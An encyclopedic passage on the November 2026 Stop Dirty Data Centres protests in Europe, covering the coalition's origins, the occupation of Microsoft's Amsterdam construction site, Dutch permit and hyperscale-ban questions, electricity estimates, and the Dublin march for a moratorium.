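# The Stop Dirty Data Centres protests of November 2026

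## The days of action and the coalition behind them

On Friday 6 and Saturday 7 November 2026, opponents of new data centres held demonstrations, meetings and online campaigns in about 15 European countries. They used the name Stop Dirty Data Centres, which belongs to a coalition of more than 100 environmental, local-democracy and digital-rights groups. All of them wanted a moratorium, or temporary halt, on large new sites. In *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*, a report for the German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, Turki (2026) writes that hundreds of people forced their way onto a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam and that police arrested up to 200. Activists also protested in the streets of London and Vienna. In Berlin, a small group rallied outside two data-centre campuses on the Friday, and more than 130 people met on the Saturday to connect local opposition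 from across Germany.

Residents and activists had fought individual data centres in Europe for years, but Turki (2026), in *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend*, described the weekend as the first synchronised action of its kind on the continent. At the time, the European Commission was pursuing a goal it had set in April 2025 of at least tripling the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

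### What a data centre is, and how much electricity it uses

A data centre is a building full of servers, computers that store data and run online services. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide for local groups, describes data centres as the warehouse-like buildings behind "the cloud". The servers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Cooling them takes more electricity and, in many designs, a good deal of water.

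Some companies build data centres for their own services, as Microsoft is doing in Amsterdam. Others are colocation providers, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. *Activists Across Europe Challenge Data Center Rush* (Turki, 2026) explains that NTT Data and Virtus, which run the two Berlin campuses, are both colocation providers. This partly explains why neighbours find it so hard to learn what a site is for, since the fence shows the landlord's name but not the tenants'. One passer-by at the Berlin rally had not known there was a data centre there.

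AI increases demand for power. Training an AI model means running huge amounts of text or images through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Using the finished model, called inference, takes little energy per answer, but people and programs request billions of answers. The chips for both jobs sit close together and draw far more power per cabinet than ordinary servers, so a developer building a data centre for AI usually wants a much bigger grid connection (the right and the physical link to draw a set amount of power from the network) than one building for email and web pages.

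It is hard to say how much of Europe's electricity consumption is due to AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Predatory Delay and Other Myths*, data centres used about 4 per cent of the EU's electricity in 2022, and the International Energy Agency forecast in 2024 that they would use almost 150,000 gigawatt-hours a year by 2026. The 2022 figure must be mostly ordinary computing, because ChatGPT was not released until November of that year.

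The coalition's call for a moratorium on "large" data centres sets no size threshold, and there is no agreed definition of "large". Legal thresholds, where they exist, differ from country to country. Britain has no formal definition even of a data centre, according to Reuters' *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres*, though the trade body techUK put the number there at around 450 in late 2024. "Hyperscale" began as an industry word for the huge, standardised sites that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves, but campaigners use it for any very large data centre. Rosa Curling of the legal campaign group Foxglove warns in *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes”* (Hegarty, 2026) that a single hyperscale site could demand a gigawatt, enough for millions of homes.

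Developers describe a site by its power in megawatts (MW), which is a rate, like the speed of a car. Electricity bills and national statistics use amounts, in megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours (GWh), which are more like the distance covered. To get from one to the other, multiply by the hours: a year has 8,760 of them. The two Berlin campuses will have a little over 100 MW of IT capacity when they are complete, so at full load their servers would use

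100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 megawatt-hours = 876 GWh a year,

with cooling on top.

Turki's estimate that the Berlin sites will need as much power as tens of thousands of households looks low. At full capacity, the sites would use 876 GWh a year, enough for about 290,000 households if each uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours, a fair round figure for Germany. Real sites run below their capacity. Max Schulze, the director of the Dutch digital-rights group Leitmotiv and one of the organisers of the November campaign, estimates that only 35 per cent of German capacity is used, but even at that rate the Berlin sites would use as much power as about 100,000 households. Curling's claim about a gigawatt is consistent with the same arithmetic, since a gigawatt at full load comes to 8,760 GWh a year, enough for some 2.9 million homes.

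### From a British campaign to a European coalition

The name comes from Britain, where the environmental charity Global Action Plan used it for two days of protest on 27 and 28 February 2026. Its call to take part, *Stop dirty data centres*, asked supporters to post under the hashtag #StopDirtyDataCentres and promised the first coordinated action by communities fighting local hyperscale sites. A photograph on the same page shows protesters with a "Stop Dirty Data Centres" banner outside the Royal Courts of Justice in London, so the slogan is probably somewhat older than the February protests.

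*Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026), Global Action Plan's own account of the two days, mostly describes local planning disputes. It starts on the Friday morning outside the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. That day the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, conceded that the effect of data centres on Britain's efforts to cut emissions was "inherently uncertain". In Iver, a Buckinghamshire village with several data-centre schemes in and around it, the residents' association took part in a flash mob. In Potters Bar, north of London, campaigners met neighbours on their way to a consultation event held by the developer, Equinix, and encouraged them to question the company. Protesters in Brick Lane, in east London, wanted social housing on an old brewery site instead of the data centre a developer had proposed.

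Protesters at North Ockenden, on London's eastern edge, targeted a 600 MW proposal, about six times the size of the Berlin campuses. Residents there expected to get 30 days to respond to more than 2,700 pages of documents, or about 90 pages a day.

The protest in central London was about AI and had little to do with land or water. Hundreds of people joined a "March Against the Machines" past the offices of AI companies and called on the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and decide how the country should use the technology. Scottish groups held two public teach-ins on data centres and planning law the following week. From the start, the campaign brought together opponents of data centre construction and people whose main concern was AI.

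Twelve organisations supported the February protests, ranging from national bodies such as Friends of the Earth and Global Justice Now to single residents' associations. All were British except Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying. The organisers' demands were milder than those of November. The Ecologist's *Hyperscale data centre protests* reports a call for stronger protection of the climate against the expansion, and Morning Star's *Climate activists organise against big tech data centres* reports that Global Action Plan asked lawmakers for stronger environmental safeguards. The Iver residents, however, wanted a moratorium on all future hyperscale development until there had been a public inquiry and local people had been given a proper say. Eight months later, more than 100 groups shared that position.

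Owen Espley is the clearest link between the two campaigns. He was Global Action Plan's community campaigns manager in March 2026, when he described the British protests as "the first visible sign of a growing movement". In November Turki quoted him as coordinator of the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition. Speaking for the whole coalition, he said that communities that had been fighting data centres were now "arriving on the political stage". The European campaign also took its name, hashtag, "days of action" label and Friday-and-Saturday format from the British one. Together, these links make it almost certain that the European campaign grew out of the British one. The public record does not establish whether Global Action Plan also employs the coalition's coordinator or handles the coalition's money.

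The contacts behind the coalition predate its name. In Euronews' *Meet the European data centre activists taking on Big Tech* (2024), Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at King's College London, described "data centre activism" as a movement only beginning to take shape, mostly through people who had come from other causes such as climate justice or digital rights. By October 2025 some of these people were working together across borders. That month Beyond Fossil Fuels (2025), a European campaign for clean power, published a poll on data centres it had commissioned with AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss branch, Friends of the Earth Ireland, Global Action Plan, the Green Web Foundation and Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, a Spanish collective whose name means "your cloud dries my river". Savanta surveyed about 1,000 people each in Ireland, Britain, Spain and Germany, and a further sample in Switzerland.

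*The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 28 July 2026) was an early public call for a Europe-wide halt. Three of those organisations were represented among its four authors, who came from the Green Web Foundation, Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, Friends of the Earth Ireland and a research group at the University of Amsterdam. They wrote in their own names and did not mention a coalition. By 4 November, Turki was calling Stop Dirty Data Centres a "new pan-European initiative", and Michelle Thorne, the paper's first author, was among the organisers in Berlin. The coalition therefore probably took its public form between late July and early November 2026, but no exact founding date has been found.

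No list of funders is available either. The European AI & Society Fund told foundations in its *Funders' briefing* that investors were expected to put a further €176 billion into European data centres over five years, and that communities were already challenging the expansion successfully. The briefing is evidence that donors were interested in campaigns of this type, but not that any of them paid for this one.

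The Stop Data Centers Coalition, an American campaign with a similar name, appears to be a separate body. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) introduced it in June. It lobbies for state and federal bills to pause construction in the United States.

### Who took part, and why

By November the campaign had spread well beyond environmental charities. Geef Tegengas, the Dutch group that called the Amsterdam action, campaigns against fossil fuels, raw material extraction and militarisation, and uses disruption as its form of protest. Caro Weber, the spokesperson for the Berlin rally, came from Interventionistische Linke, a network of the German radical left. Arte es Ética, an association of Spanish-speaking artists, organised an action on social media. In England the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power,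 used the occasion to lobby a planning committee. In *Stop Dirty Data Centres*, Godfrey (2026) sets out the organisation's case against a £900 million "innovation district", with major data-centre and high-performance computing facilities, on protected Green Belt land in Oxfordshire.

A group could run an event under the common name without being a member of the coalition, and press reports seldom distinguish the two, but they do show how widely the participants differed. Godfrey argues that the point of a moratorium "is not to reject digital infrastructure" but to gain time to ask who owns it and who benefits. Some placards in Amsterdam read "We say No to AI!" Schulze opposes further building for a practical reason, arguing that existing capacity is largely idle. At the Saturday conference in Berlin, people who use blockades and sabotage exchanged experiences with people who organise around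 local council meetings.

The coalition made room for all of them with a long list of grievances. On its website Stop Dirty Data Centres gives nine reasons to act. It argues that:

- neighbourhoods lose green space, drinking water and clean air, and people who live near the sites suffer from noise, heat and more respiratory disease;
- data centres receive large public subsidies but create few jobs, while the AI services inside them destroy jobs and weaken workers elsewhere;
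- household energy bills climb while developers get discounted rates, and new homes wait or stand empty because data centres have taken the available grid connections;
- fossil fuels increasingly power the sites, which also need the most cooling water in hot weather, when people and nature are short of it;
- big technology companies lobby for fast-track approval, work in secrecy and distort democratic decisions;
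- more AI data centres will feed addictive and manipulative services in the middle of a mental health crisis among the young;
- AI carries digital surveillance into every part of life, including public services;
- armed forces use data centres for warfare and surveillance, and talk of national security shields the contracts from scrutiny;
- mining and hardware manufacture displace communities and pollute land and water, and operators discard specialised chips every few years as harmful waste.

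The point about empty homes links to a London Assembly report, and another links to a journal article on chatbots and self-harm. The other points are made without a linked source.

The list mixes complaints about the data centres' local effects with complaints about what their servers are used for. A planning authority can measure noise, water use and the load on the grid, and can refuse a permit because of them. It has almost no say over whether a customer uses the servers for chatbots, policing or weapons. Weber tied the two together at the Berlin rally by calling data centres "black boxes", saying that nobody outside knows whether they are used to make deepfakes or run automated weapons, and that there is "zero democratic control" over either. A halt to construction would be a limited remedy for that, since it would not affect servers already running, but it has the practical merit of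 giving activists a physical place to protest. Turki saw the same logic in the protest, as activists opposed a largely intangible industry by targeting its physical sites.

### How many protests there were

Counts of the protests vary with the date and with what each source counted. On 4 November, before the event, Turki reported more than 100 groups and coordinated action in at least nine capitals. On 5 November, two headlines in Euronews' French edition gave the figures that later became standard. The French version of *Protesters across Europe to call for freeze on energy hungry data centres* (2026) gave more than 100 organisations, and the French version of *Proteste in ganz Europe gegen energiehungrige Rechenzentren* (2026) gave groups in 15 countries. On 6 November, Turki wrote of around 100 groups from 15 countries. Her report of 10 November, after the event, again gave more than 100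 groups and counted a dozen actions in European cities.

The figures for groups and countries roughly agree, but they are hardly independent, because reporters very likely took them from the coalition. The groups came from 15 countries, but the number of countries where actions took place may differ. A figure of 16 countries has also circulated, which one late addition could explain.

The number of events is much less certain. Totals of 80 and almost 100 have circulated, but both are hard to trace to a dated count. They need not contradict Turki's count of a dozen, because she was counting actions in cities, while the coalition's calendar also included other kinds of events. It listed an artists' social media campaign and an evening of workshops and round tables in Paris, which the environmental movement Les Soulèvements de la Terre organised on 5 November, the day before the days of action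 began. Counting every calendar entry would give a far higher number than counting only events that drew crowds, and neither count would show how many people came.

The coalition did not organise most of these events. Local groups supplied the details, and the coalition put them on a map on its website. It offered the site in six languages and the slogan in several more, including Welsh, Breton and Scots ("Stoap the Clarty Data Centres"). In a disclaimer beside the map, the coalition said that the information came from third parties and that it "assumes no responsibility for the events listed", for mistakes in the listings or for anything readers might do because of them. It also committed itself to non-violence and to the democratic rights to speak out, assemble and protest.

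This was a sensible precaution for a loose network, because it let a residents' association and a group that occupies building sites appear under one name without either having to answer for the other. It also left unclear the coalition's position on participants who broke the law. In Amsterdam, Geef Tegengas issued the call to action, and people from the group climbed onto the roof of the unfinished building and let off coloured smoke. The photograph of them on netzpolitik.org carries a copyright line in the name of Stop Dirty Data Centres.

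## Amsterdam: the break-in at Microsoft's construction site

Geef Tegengas announced its Amsterdam action more than two weeks ahead, in a call that Krebbers posted on the left-wing site Doorbraak on 20 October (*6 november, Amsterdam*, Krebbers, 2026). The group asked for help to stop the "mega data centre" being built for Microsoft in the city and gave five reasons: the data centre would use as much electricity as all the households in Amsterdam, delay the building of 30,000 homes, make Big Tech more powerful, help armies expand their digital weapons and surveillance, and depend on minerals mined under horrific conditions in the Global South. The call ended with the slogan "No data centre in Amsterdam! No data centre anywhere!"

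The site is on the Plimsollweg, a road in the port area near Sloterdijk, west of the city centre. Dozens of activists had already occupied and blockaded it in June 2026, according to the news agency ANP in Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). Geef Tegengas and Extinction Rebellion also demonstrated against the project over the summer, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported.

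### Friday 6 November

Mayor Femke Halsema banned the action. The ban probably applied only to the occupation that Geef Tegengas planned, not to all protest on the Plimsollweg, because police also spoke of an assigned place for the demonstration and a support rally went ahead beside the site.

Police stopped one group on its way to the site because, they said, its members were carrying equipment to get onto it. Officers told them several times to hand it over, which "led to resistance and with it to confrontations", according to the police statement in Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum* (2026).

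Activists broke into the site that morning. ANP's reporter saw riot police use batons and pepper spray to control about thirty people still outside the fence. Those inside climbed the scaffolding and a crane, hung a banner that read "down with datacentre, fuck AI" and sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations. Some set off flares, and some put up Palestinian flags.

It is unclear whether the occupation stopped any work. In eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026), the French agency AFP wrote that the activists halted work for the day. ANP wrote only that nobody was working there that Friday. Geef Tegengas had published the date in October, so the builders may have closed the site in advance.

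By mid-afternoon riot police were pushing the occupiers back with their shields. Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) describes officers telling them through a megaphone to leave or risk arrest, while the crowd chanted "Free, free Palestine" and "Stop the bombing". Some left voluntarily. Police arrested the rest on suspicion of trespass and used three city buses to take them to the cells. About fifty supporters outside the fence shouted "You are not alone".

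All of those arrested were free by Saturday afternoon. Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026) puts the final number of arrests at 218 and adds that one person spent the night in a police cell. Police said that the protesters had forced their way in and caused damage, and that some were carrying items that probably came from the site. ANP reported that "the data centre" was filing a criminal complaint for trespass, damage and burglary, but did not name a company. The complainant is most likely the developer, Pure DC. No later report of charges or a trial has been found, so the allegations of damage and theft rest only on statements by the police and the complainant.

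There were also complaints about the police. Anke Bakker, who leads the Party for the Animals on the city council, was at the support rally. Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray*, citing the newspaper Het Parool, reports that Bakker was shocked by accounts of police violence during the storming of the site. She planned to ask the Amnesty International observers who were present for their opinion, and then to raise the matter with Halsema in the council. Bakker was relying on what others said, but ANP's reporter saw the batons and pepper spray in use, so the open question is whether they were proportionate. No finding by Amnesty or count of injuries seems to have come out.

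A Microsoft spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company respected people's right to express their views peacefully but did "not condone any actions that are unlawful" or that endanger people, according to ABC News' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026). Stijn Grove, director of the Dutch data centre trade association, called the action violent and unacceptable in EenVandaag's *Protest tegen 'stroomslurpend' Microsoft-datacenter, maar kunnen we zonder?* (2026), and the association pointed out that payments, health care, education and working from home all depend on data centres. That is a fair defence of data centres in general, but it has less force for a site whose only tenant has not told the government what it will run there.

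### How many people, and how many arrests

Reports of the crowd range from dozens to about 500, mostly because they describe different moments and groups. ANP saw dozens of people on the site around noon. *Activists breach Microsoft data centre construction site as protests spread in Europe* (Sterling, 2026) reports that more than 100 marched up arm in arm before the break-in. AFP wrote that several hundred occupied the site. In the local paper De Westkrant, *Demonstratie bij datacenter in aanbouw in Sloterdijk, terrein bezet* (van Harten, 2026) reports that hundreds were demonstrating on the Plimsollweg. The organisers estimated that about 200 of them were inside the fence, but officers on the spot thought there were fewer.

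The arrests suggest that the organisers' figure was more accurate. Police held 218 people for trespass. Even if they included all thirty people ANP saw outside the fence, nearly 190 must have been inside, and others had left before the arrests began. A total of 500 is possible only if the support rally was much bigger than the fifty people ANP saw at the fence that afternoon, and nobody seems to have published a count of the rally.

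The reported number of arrests changed because police took time to process so many people. On Friday evening police estimated between 150 and 200, which is the source of Turki's "up to 200", and on Saturday they gave the exact figure. A report of a single arrest may date from early on Friday, or someone may have misread the line about the one person who stayed overnight.

### Whose protest it was

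Geef Tegengas, which the Associated Press translates as "Push Back", planned the occupation and wanted to stop construction for good. "Nobody needs it," said its spokesperson, Nathan Timmer, who promised more protests until the building work ends. He described to AFP "so many struggles that come together in this data centre", and people at the fence raised different concerns. One shouted that AI makes you lazy and stupid. Another feared that people with little money would go without electricity because Microsoft needed AI. A third had come because it was impossible to find out how much energy and water the site would use, and thought the public should know before anyone decided.

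The police named two groups, Geef Tegengas and Fossielvrij, a campaign against fossil fuels. AFP reported that both entered the site, but ANP's reporter saw the Fossielvrij supporters outside, chanting at the fence. A photograph from that day in The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026) supports ANP's account. Its caption lists Fossielvrij, Extinction Rebellion, Scientists for Future, the campaign platform DeGoedeZaak, Schulze's group Leitmotiv and a residents' group from Amsterdam Zuidoost, all protesting as part of the European action. They complained that construction, above all for AI, was going too fast for citizens to have a say. Fossielvrij therefore probably took part mainly in the legal protest, though some of its supporters may have entered the site.

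Accounts differ on how large a part pro-Palestinian activists played. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, credits them with the occupation and writes that they turned up at an action organised by Geef Tegengas. The Associated Press says only that they joined in, and ANP identified the people on the site as Geef Tegengas. The two groups may not have been distinct, because Geef Tegengas had been campaigning against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military since at least August 2025 and its members had good reason to bring Palestinian flags.

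The support rally was clearly part of the coalition's days of action, but the occupation may not have been. AFP describes it as a response to the coalition's call, and it took place on the right day. Yet the October call mentions neither the coalition nor a moratorium, and "no data centre anywhere" goes well beyond a temporary halt. The occupation also fits badly with the coalition's public commitment to non-violence, at least if the police account of the morning is accurate. On this evidence, Geef Tegengas ran its own campaign and timed its biggest action to coincide with the European days of action. Most of the international press coverage of those days then came from Amsterdam.

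### Three towers for one tenant

Pure DC, a British developer, is building three 85-metre towers of 26 MW each for about €1 billion, and Microsoft has rented all 78 MW. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* reports that the newspaper NRC revealed the lease in January 2026 and that Microsoft confirmed to NRC that it would be the only user, which it does not normally disclose.

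On paper, the towers belong to three companies, FalconConnect 1, 2 and 3, at numbers 3, 13 and 23. They appear in Provincie Noord-Holland's *Beoordeling milieueffectrapportageplicht* (2022), the province's decision that the project did not need an environmental impact assessment.

The fullest public account of the permits is a set of written answers that the housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, sent on 2 April 2026 to two members of parliament from the Party for the Animals. The answers appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the lower house's record of such questions. The first plans date from 2016. The city received an application for a building permit in December 2019 and granted it on 6 November 2020, exactly six years before the break-in. The permit allowed the towers to exceed the zoning plan's height limit. The developer applied for environmental permits,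 one for each tower, in April 2022, and the province agreed in July 2025. An appeal against them was still pending in April 2026.

Amsterdam had its own pauses on new data centres in 2019 and 2025, but neither stopped the towers. The second came too late. The first, which ran for a year from July 2019, should have been a bigger obstacle because the building application arrived in the middle of it. The minister did not explain why it made no difference. The city issued the permit four months after that pause ended, so it may have put the application aside until then.

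Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the plan for the second tower while it was still easy to object. When the province granted the permit, its notice recorded no objections to the draft (Provincie Noord-Holland, 2025). The first organised protest came five months later, in a letter of 10 December 2025 from the public-interest legal foundation PILP on behalf of several groups, including Leitmotiv and DeGoedeZaak, which were both on the Plimsollweg the following November. The groups argued that a functioning democracy should be able to reconsider decisions it took years ago. The minister replied that the city and the province could do so in principle, but would have to consider legal certainty and compensation. The minister knew of no way to revoke or change the permit unless new environmental law applied.

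Residents of Amsterdam Zuidoost, on the other side of the city, acted earlier, while the permit for a data centre there was still a draft. The authorities published the draft on 7 July 2026. The data centre, owned by the American company Equinix, would need 1.1 billion litres of drinking water a year once complete in 2036. Dylan Bakker, a local man, read about it in the newspaper during a very hot, dry summer and posted an appeal on Instagram. By the August deadline the authorities had received more than 400 objections. These may not stop Equinix either, but the authorities have to deal with them before deciding on the permit.

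### Does the hyperscale ban apply?

The towers escape the national ban on hyperscale data centres, but not because they have three separate permits. Gore-Langton reports that critics usually say the site escapes the ban because on paper it is three smaller data centres. At question time in the Tweede Kamer on 27 January 2026, a member of parliament called the division into three a trick. In EenVandaag, the technology expert Danny Mekic called the project an example of companies finding loopholes.

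The ban began on 16 February 2022 as a preparatory decision, a Dutch legal device that freezes certain kinds of building while the government writes a permanent rule. The government renewed it twice, then made it permanent from 1 January 2024 with the *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023), published in the Staatsblad. The decree forbids new hyperscale data centres everywhere except in parts of two northern municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland. The law firm CMS explains in *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed* that the national planning strategy had already named these as the preferred locations for them. Microsoft's Dutch data centres are in Hollands Kroon, at Middenmeer.

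For the purposes of the rule, a hyperscale data centre has

- a built floor area of more than 10 hectares, and
- a grid connection of 70 MW or more.

A site must meet both conditions. The three Plimsollweg towers have a connection of 33 MW each, or 99 MW in total, which is well over the limit. But their combined built floor area is 2.2 hectares, less than a quarter of what the rule requires, so the minister called the division into three irrelevant.

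It would not have helped the developer anyway. The explanatory notes to the second preparatory decision, in the Staatscourant (2022), the government gazette, treat several smaller buildings on one site as one hyperscale data centre if they form a single whole in ownership, control or management and use. Three towers by one developer for one tenant seem clearly to meet that condition.

The province is partly to blame for the confusion. DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026) reports that the province first told provincial councillors that the three separate data centres "do not meet the criteria for a hyperscale". Critics who talk about a trick on paper are repeating that answer. Later, according to Techzine, the province accepted that the project could be seen as one data centre and stressed instead that the plans were older than the ban.

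The height of the buildings probably matters much more. The figure of 2.2 hectares is most likely the area of ground that the three towers cover. It works out at about 7,300 square metres a tower, which is a believable footprint for a large data centre but very little for the total floor area of an 85-metre building. If each tower has only five storeys of equal size, the same floors laid out flat would cover 11 hectares, and the ban would apply. Mekic nearly made this point when remarking that the permit was for towers "instead of flat buildings".

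The three towers were probably not designed to evade the ban, because the application for them went in more than two years before anyone had set a threshold. But the minister confirmed that the same towers would still fall outside the ban if someone applied for them today, and described the double condition as a deliberate choice by the legislature. Municipalities and provinces may set stricter rules. After a motion in parliament, the government promised to look into whether it needs further policy for future cases.

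The city has defended the project by saying that it must keep to its earlier agreements. In the summer of 2025 the alderman Steven van Weyenberg called the arrival of six new data centres, including this one, "good governance", although together they would double the electricity use of the city's existing data centres. Neither DutchNews.nl nor Techzine quotes a reply from Pure DC. Microsoft told NRC that it was committed to fitting data centres carefully into their surroundings, with high standards of energy efficiency and an open dialogue with local people. The province obtained two changes: the developer dropped its plan to use groundwater, and the towers will be able to supply waste heat to a heating plant planned across the street. Dropping the groundwater plan answers part of Timmer's charge that the site will use "a ridiculous amount of water", but no figure for its total water use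 seems to be public.

### As much electricity as all Amsterdam?

The most repeated claim about the site compares its electricity use with that of a city, and it comes in at least four versions. Geef Tegengas compares it with all the households in Amsterdam, and Gore-Langton, citing NRC's January article, with the whole of Amsterdam. But two January summaries of the same article name Haarlem, a city of about 165,000 people to the west. DutchNews.nl wrote "the city of Haarlem", and Techzine "all households in Haarlem". Amsterdam has almost six times as many people. Gore-Langton's November version looks like a slip, perhaps a mixture of NRC's comparison and the activists'.

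The largest amount the site could use is easy to work out. At full load all year, its stated capacity gives

78 MW × 8,760 hours = 683 GWh,

and its whole grid connection gives

99 MW × 8,760 hours = 867 GWh.

The minister gave the larger figure and said it would take 22 of the newest offshore wind turbines to supply it. Most likely the 78 MW is for the servers alone, as is usual in the industry, and the rest of the connection is for cooling, other equipment and some reserve. Actual use will be lower than 867 GWh, as at any site.

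Neither Geef Tegengas nor the press reports give an official figure for household electricity use in Amsterdam, so this comparison uses an estimated average. The Firewall equates Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer, which draws about 134 MW on average, with almost half a million households. That makes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per household a year, somewhat less than the round German figure used for Berlin. At this rate, 683 GWh would supply about 285,000 of Amsterdam's close to half a million households, and 867 GWh about 360,000.

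By this measure, the activists' claim is too high, though not wildly so. At full load, the site would use roughly 60 to 75 per cent as much electricity as the city's households. To reach 100 per cent, Microsoft would have to use its whole connection around the clock, and the average household would have to use only about 1,800 kilowatt-hours a year. That household figure is conceivable in a city of small flats, but it is absurd to expect Microsoft to use the whole connection all the time.

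The claim about the whole of Amsterdam is wrong. A city's electricity also runs its offices, shops, trams, port, factories and existing data centres. If the Plimsollweg towers are one of six new projects that will together double the data centres' consumption, the existing data centres alone must use more than the towers will. A rough comparison with population also contradicts the claim. If Middenmeer's 134 MW is a little over 1 per cent of Dutch electricity, as The Firewall reports, the towers' 78 MW would be about 0.6 per cent, while Amsterdam has about 5 per cent of the population.

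By contrast, NRC's comparison to Haarlem's households, as Techzine words it, understates how much electricity the servers in the three buildings could use. Haarlem has perhaps 75,000 households, which would use about 180 GWh a year, only a quarter of what the servers could draw. A comparison to "the city of Haarlem", which includes its businesses, is probably more accurate.

### The homes waiting for a connection

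Geef Tegengas's second claim, that the data centre will delay 30,000 homes, takes its number from the city's warning about its overloaded grid. At the time of the NRC article, 591 customers of the grid operator Liander were waiting for a new or higher-capacity connection in Amsterdam. The city expected the shortage to last at least another ten years, and the shortage threatened to delay 30,000 homes. Fifty planned schools and nurseries could not go ahead, and fifty existing ones could not be renovated.

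The shortage is citywide, and one data centre cannot be responsible for the entire queue, but it does make the queue longer. Asked whether the project would leave less space and power for homes, care and schools, the minister answered "yes". The developer had contracted its share of the grid, probably in 2019, before the operator declared the network full. The contract was a private one between the developer and the grid operator, so no public body decided to put Microsoft ahead of housing.

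In April 2024 the Dutch regulator introduced an order of priority for scarce grid capacity that puts housing ahead of commercial data centres. A developer who asked for 99 MW in Amsterdam today would queue behind the homes. The Plimsollweg project keeps its place because it signed before the change, which is galling to people who are still waiting. The city plans a new district of 40,000 to 70,000 homes, called Haven-Stad, in the same port area. Fahid Minhas, director of the developers' association Neprom, told a magazine of the estate agents' association NVM that it was bitter to see a hyperscale site take so much of the available power there. Unlike Geef Tegengas, housing developers do not object to Microsoft or to AI.

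Smaller data centre companies have a similar complaint. Rick Pijpers, who founded a cooperative of Dutch providers, told NRC that everything was going to the Americans and that hardly any space or power was left for local data centres.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Timmer's most serious accusation was that the towers would serve "AI warfare" and genocide. In its statement that day, Geef Tegengas said Microsoft hosts data for the Israeli army and for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

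In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing vast amounts of data on Palestinians on Microsoft servers, some of them in the Netherlands. The members of parliament who questioned the minister spoke of tens of millions of hours of recorded phone calls. Within days, Geef Tegengas activists climbed onto the roof of a Microsoft data centre near Middenmeer, as Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* (2025) reports. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services in question for the Israeli defence ministry because such use broke its terms.

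None of this happened at the Plimsollweg, where there was no data centre yet. In October 2025, Microsoft said its Dutch data centres were in Middenmeer (Microsoft, 2025), though it also rents space elsewhere, including in Haarlemmermeer, south-west of Amsterdam. The new towers are linked to the Israeli military through Microsoft, their future tenant. No published evidence shows that Microsoft intends to use the towers for military customers, and nothing supports the claim that they will be used only for that purpose.

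The government's reassurance is also weak. The minister thought it unlikely that the site would serve the purposes reported in 2025 because Microsoft had announced that it had ended the service. But the announcement covered only particular services and did not end all of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military, to which the company has acknowledged selling cloud and computing software. The government also has no information about what Microsoft will run in the towers, and no law obliges a data centre's customers to tell the Dutch authorities what they store or process there. If another investigation like the one in 2025 were needed, journalists would probably have to do it again.

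## Dublin: the march for a halt to new data centres

On Saturday 7 November, the day after the Amsterdam break-in, about 2,000 people marched through the centre of Dublin to demand a moratorium on new data centres. It was a conventional march and probably the biggest event of the days of action. The marchers met at noon at the Garden of Remembrance and walked to the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament. Press reports mention no arrests.

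Friends of the Earth Ireland, an environmental charity, organised the march. It promised in *Join our protest for a data centre moratorium* (2026) that community groups with big data centre projects in their neighbourhoods would lead it. The best documented of these groups is Data Centre Awareness Kildare, from the county south-west of Dublin. A photograph in The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026) shows Lesley Cowper and members of the group preparing banners. The charity said in a statement in the Westmeath Examiner's *March in Dublin to demand immediate moratorium on new data centres* (2026) that politicians also marched, but did not name them.

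*AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, attributes the attendance figure to RTÉ, the national broadcaster. Friends of the Earth Ireland gave the same number. RTÉ filmed the march and could judge its size, but it may have taken the number from the organiser, so the two sources may not be independent. No police count seems to be public.

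The Irish Times' *‘They are tearing communities apart’* (2026) calls the march the first national protest against data centres in Dublin and says its recurring themes were energy bills and a lack of transparency. Dublin People's *Dáil protest over data centres as families face soaring bills* (2025) reports that campaigners protested outside the Dáil in October 2025 over data centres and the cost of heating and power.

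Rosi Leonard, who leads the charity's data centre campaign, asked the government to

- halt new data centres,
- place firm limits on the expansion of existing ones, and
- have the risks to the energy and water systems independently assessed.

Earlier in the year, Friends of the Earth Ireland had said the halt should last until a full cost-benefit analysis was complete. This was a much more limited demand than that of the Amsterdam occupiers, who wanted "no data centre anywhere".

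The number of events across Europe is disputed. The Irish call to protest listed 80 events in 16 countries, while The Irish Times reported almost 100 protests, also in 16 countries, the day before the march. Both figures probably come from the coalition's calendar on different dates.

### Nearly a quarter of the electricity

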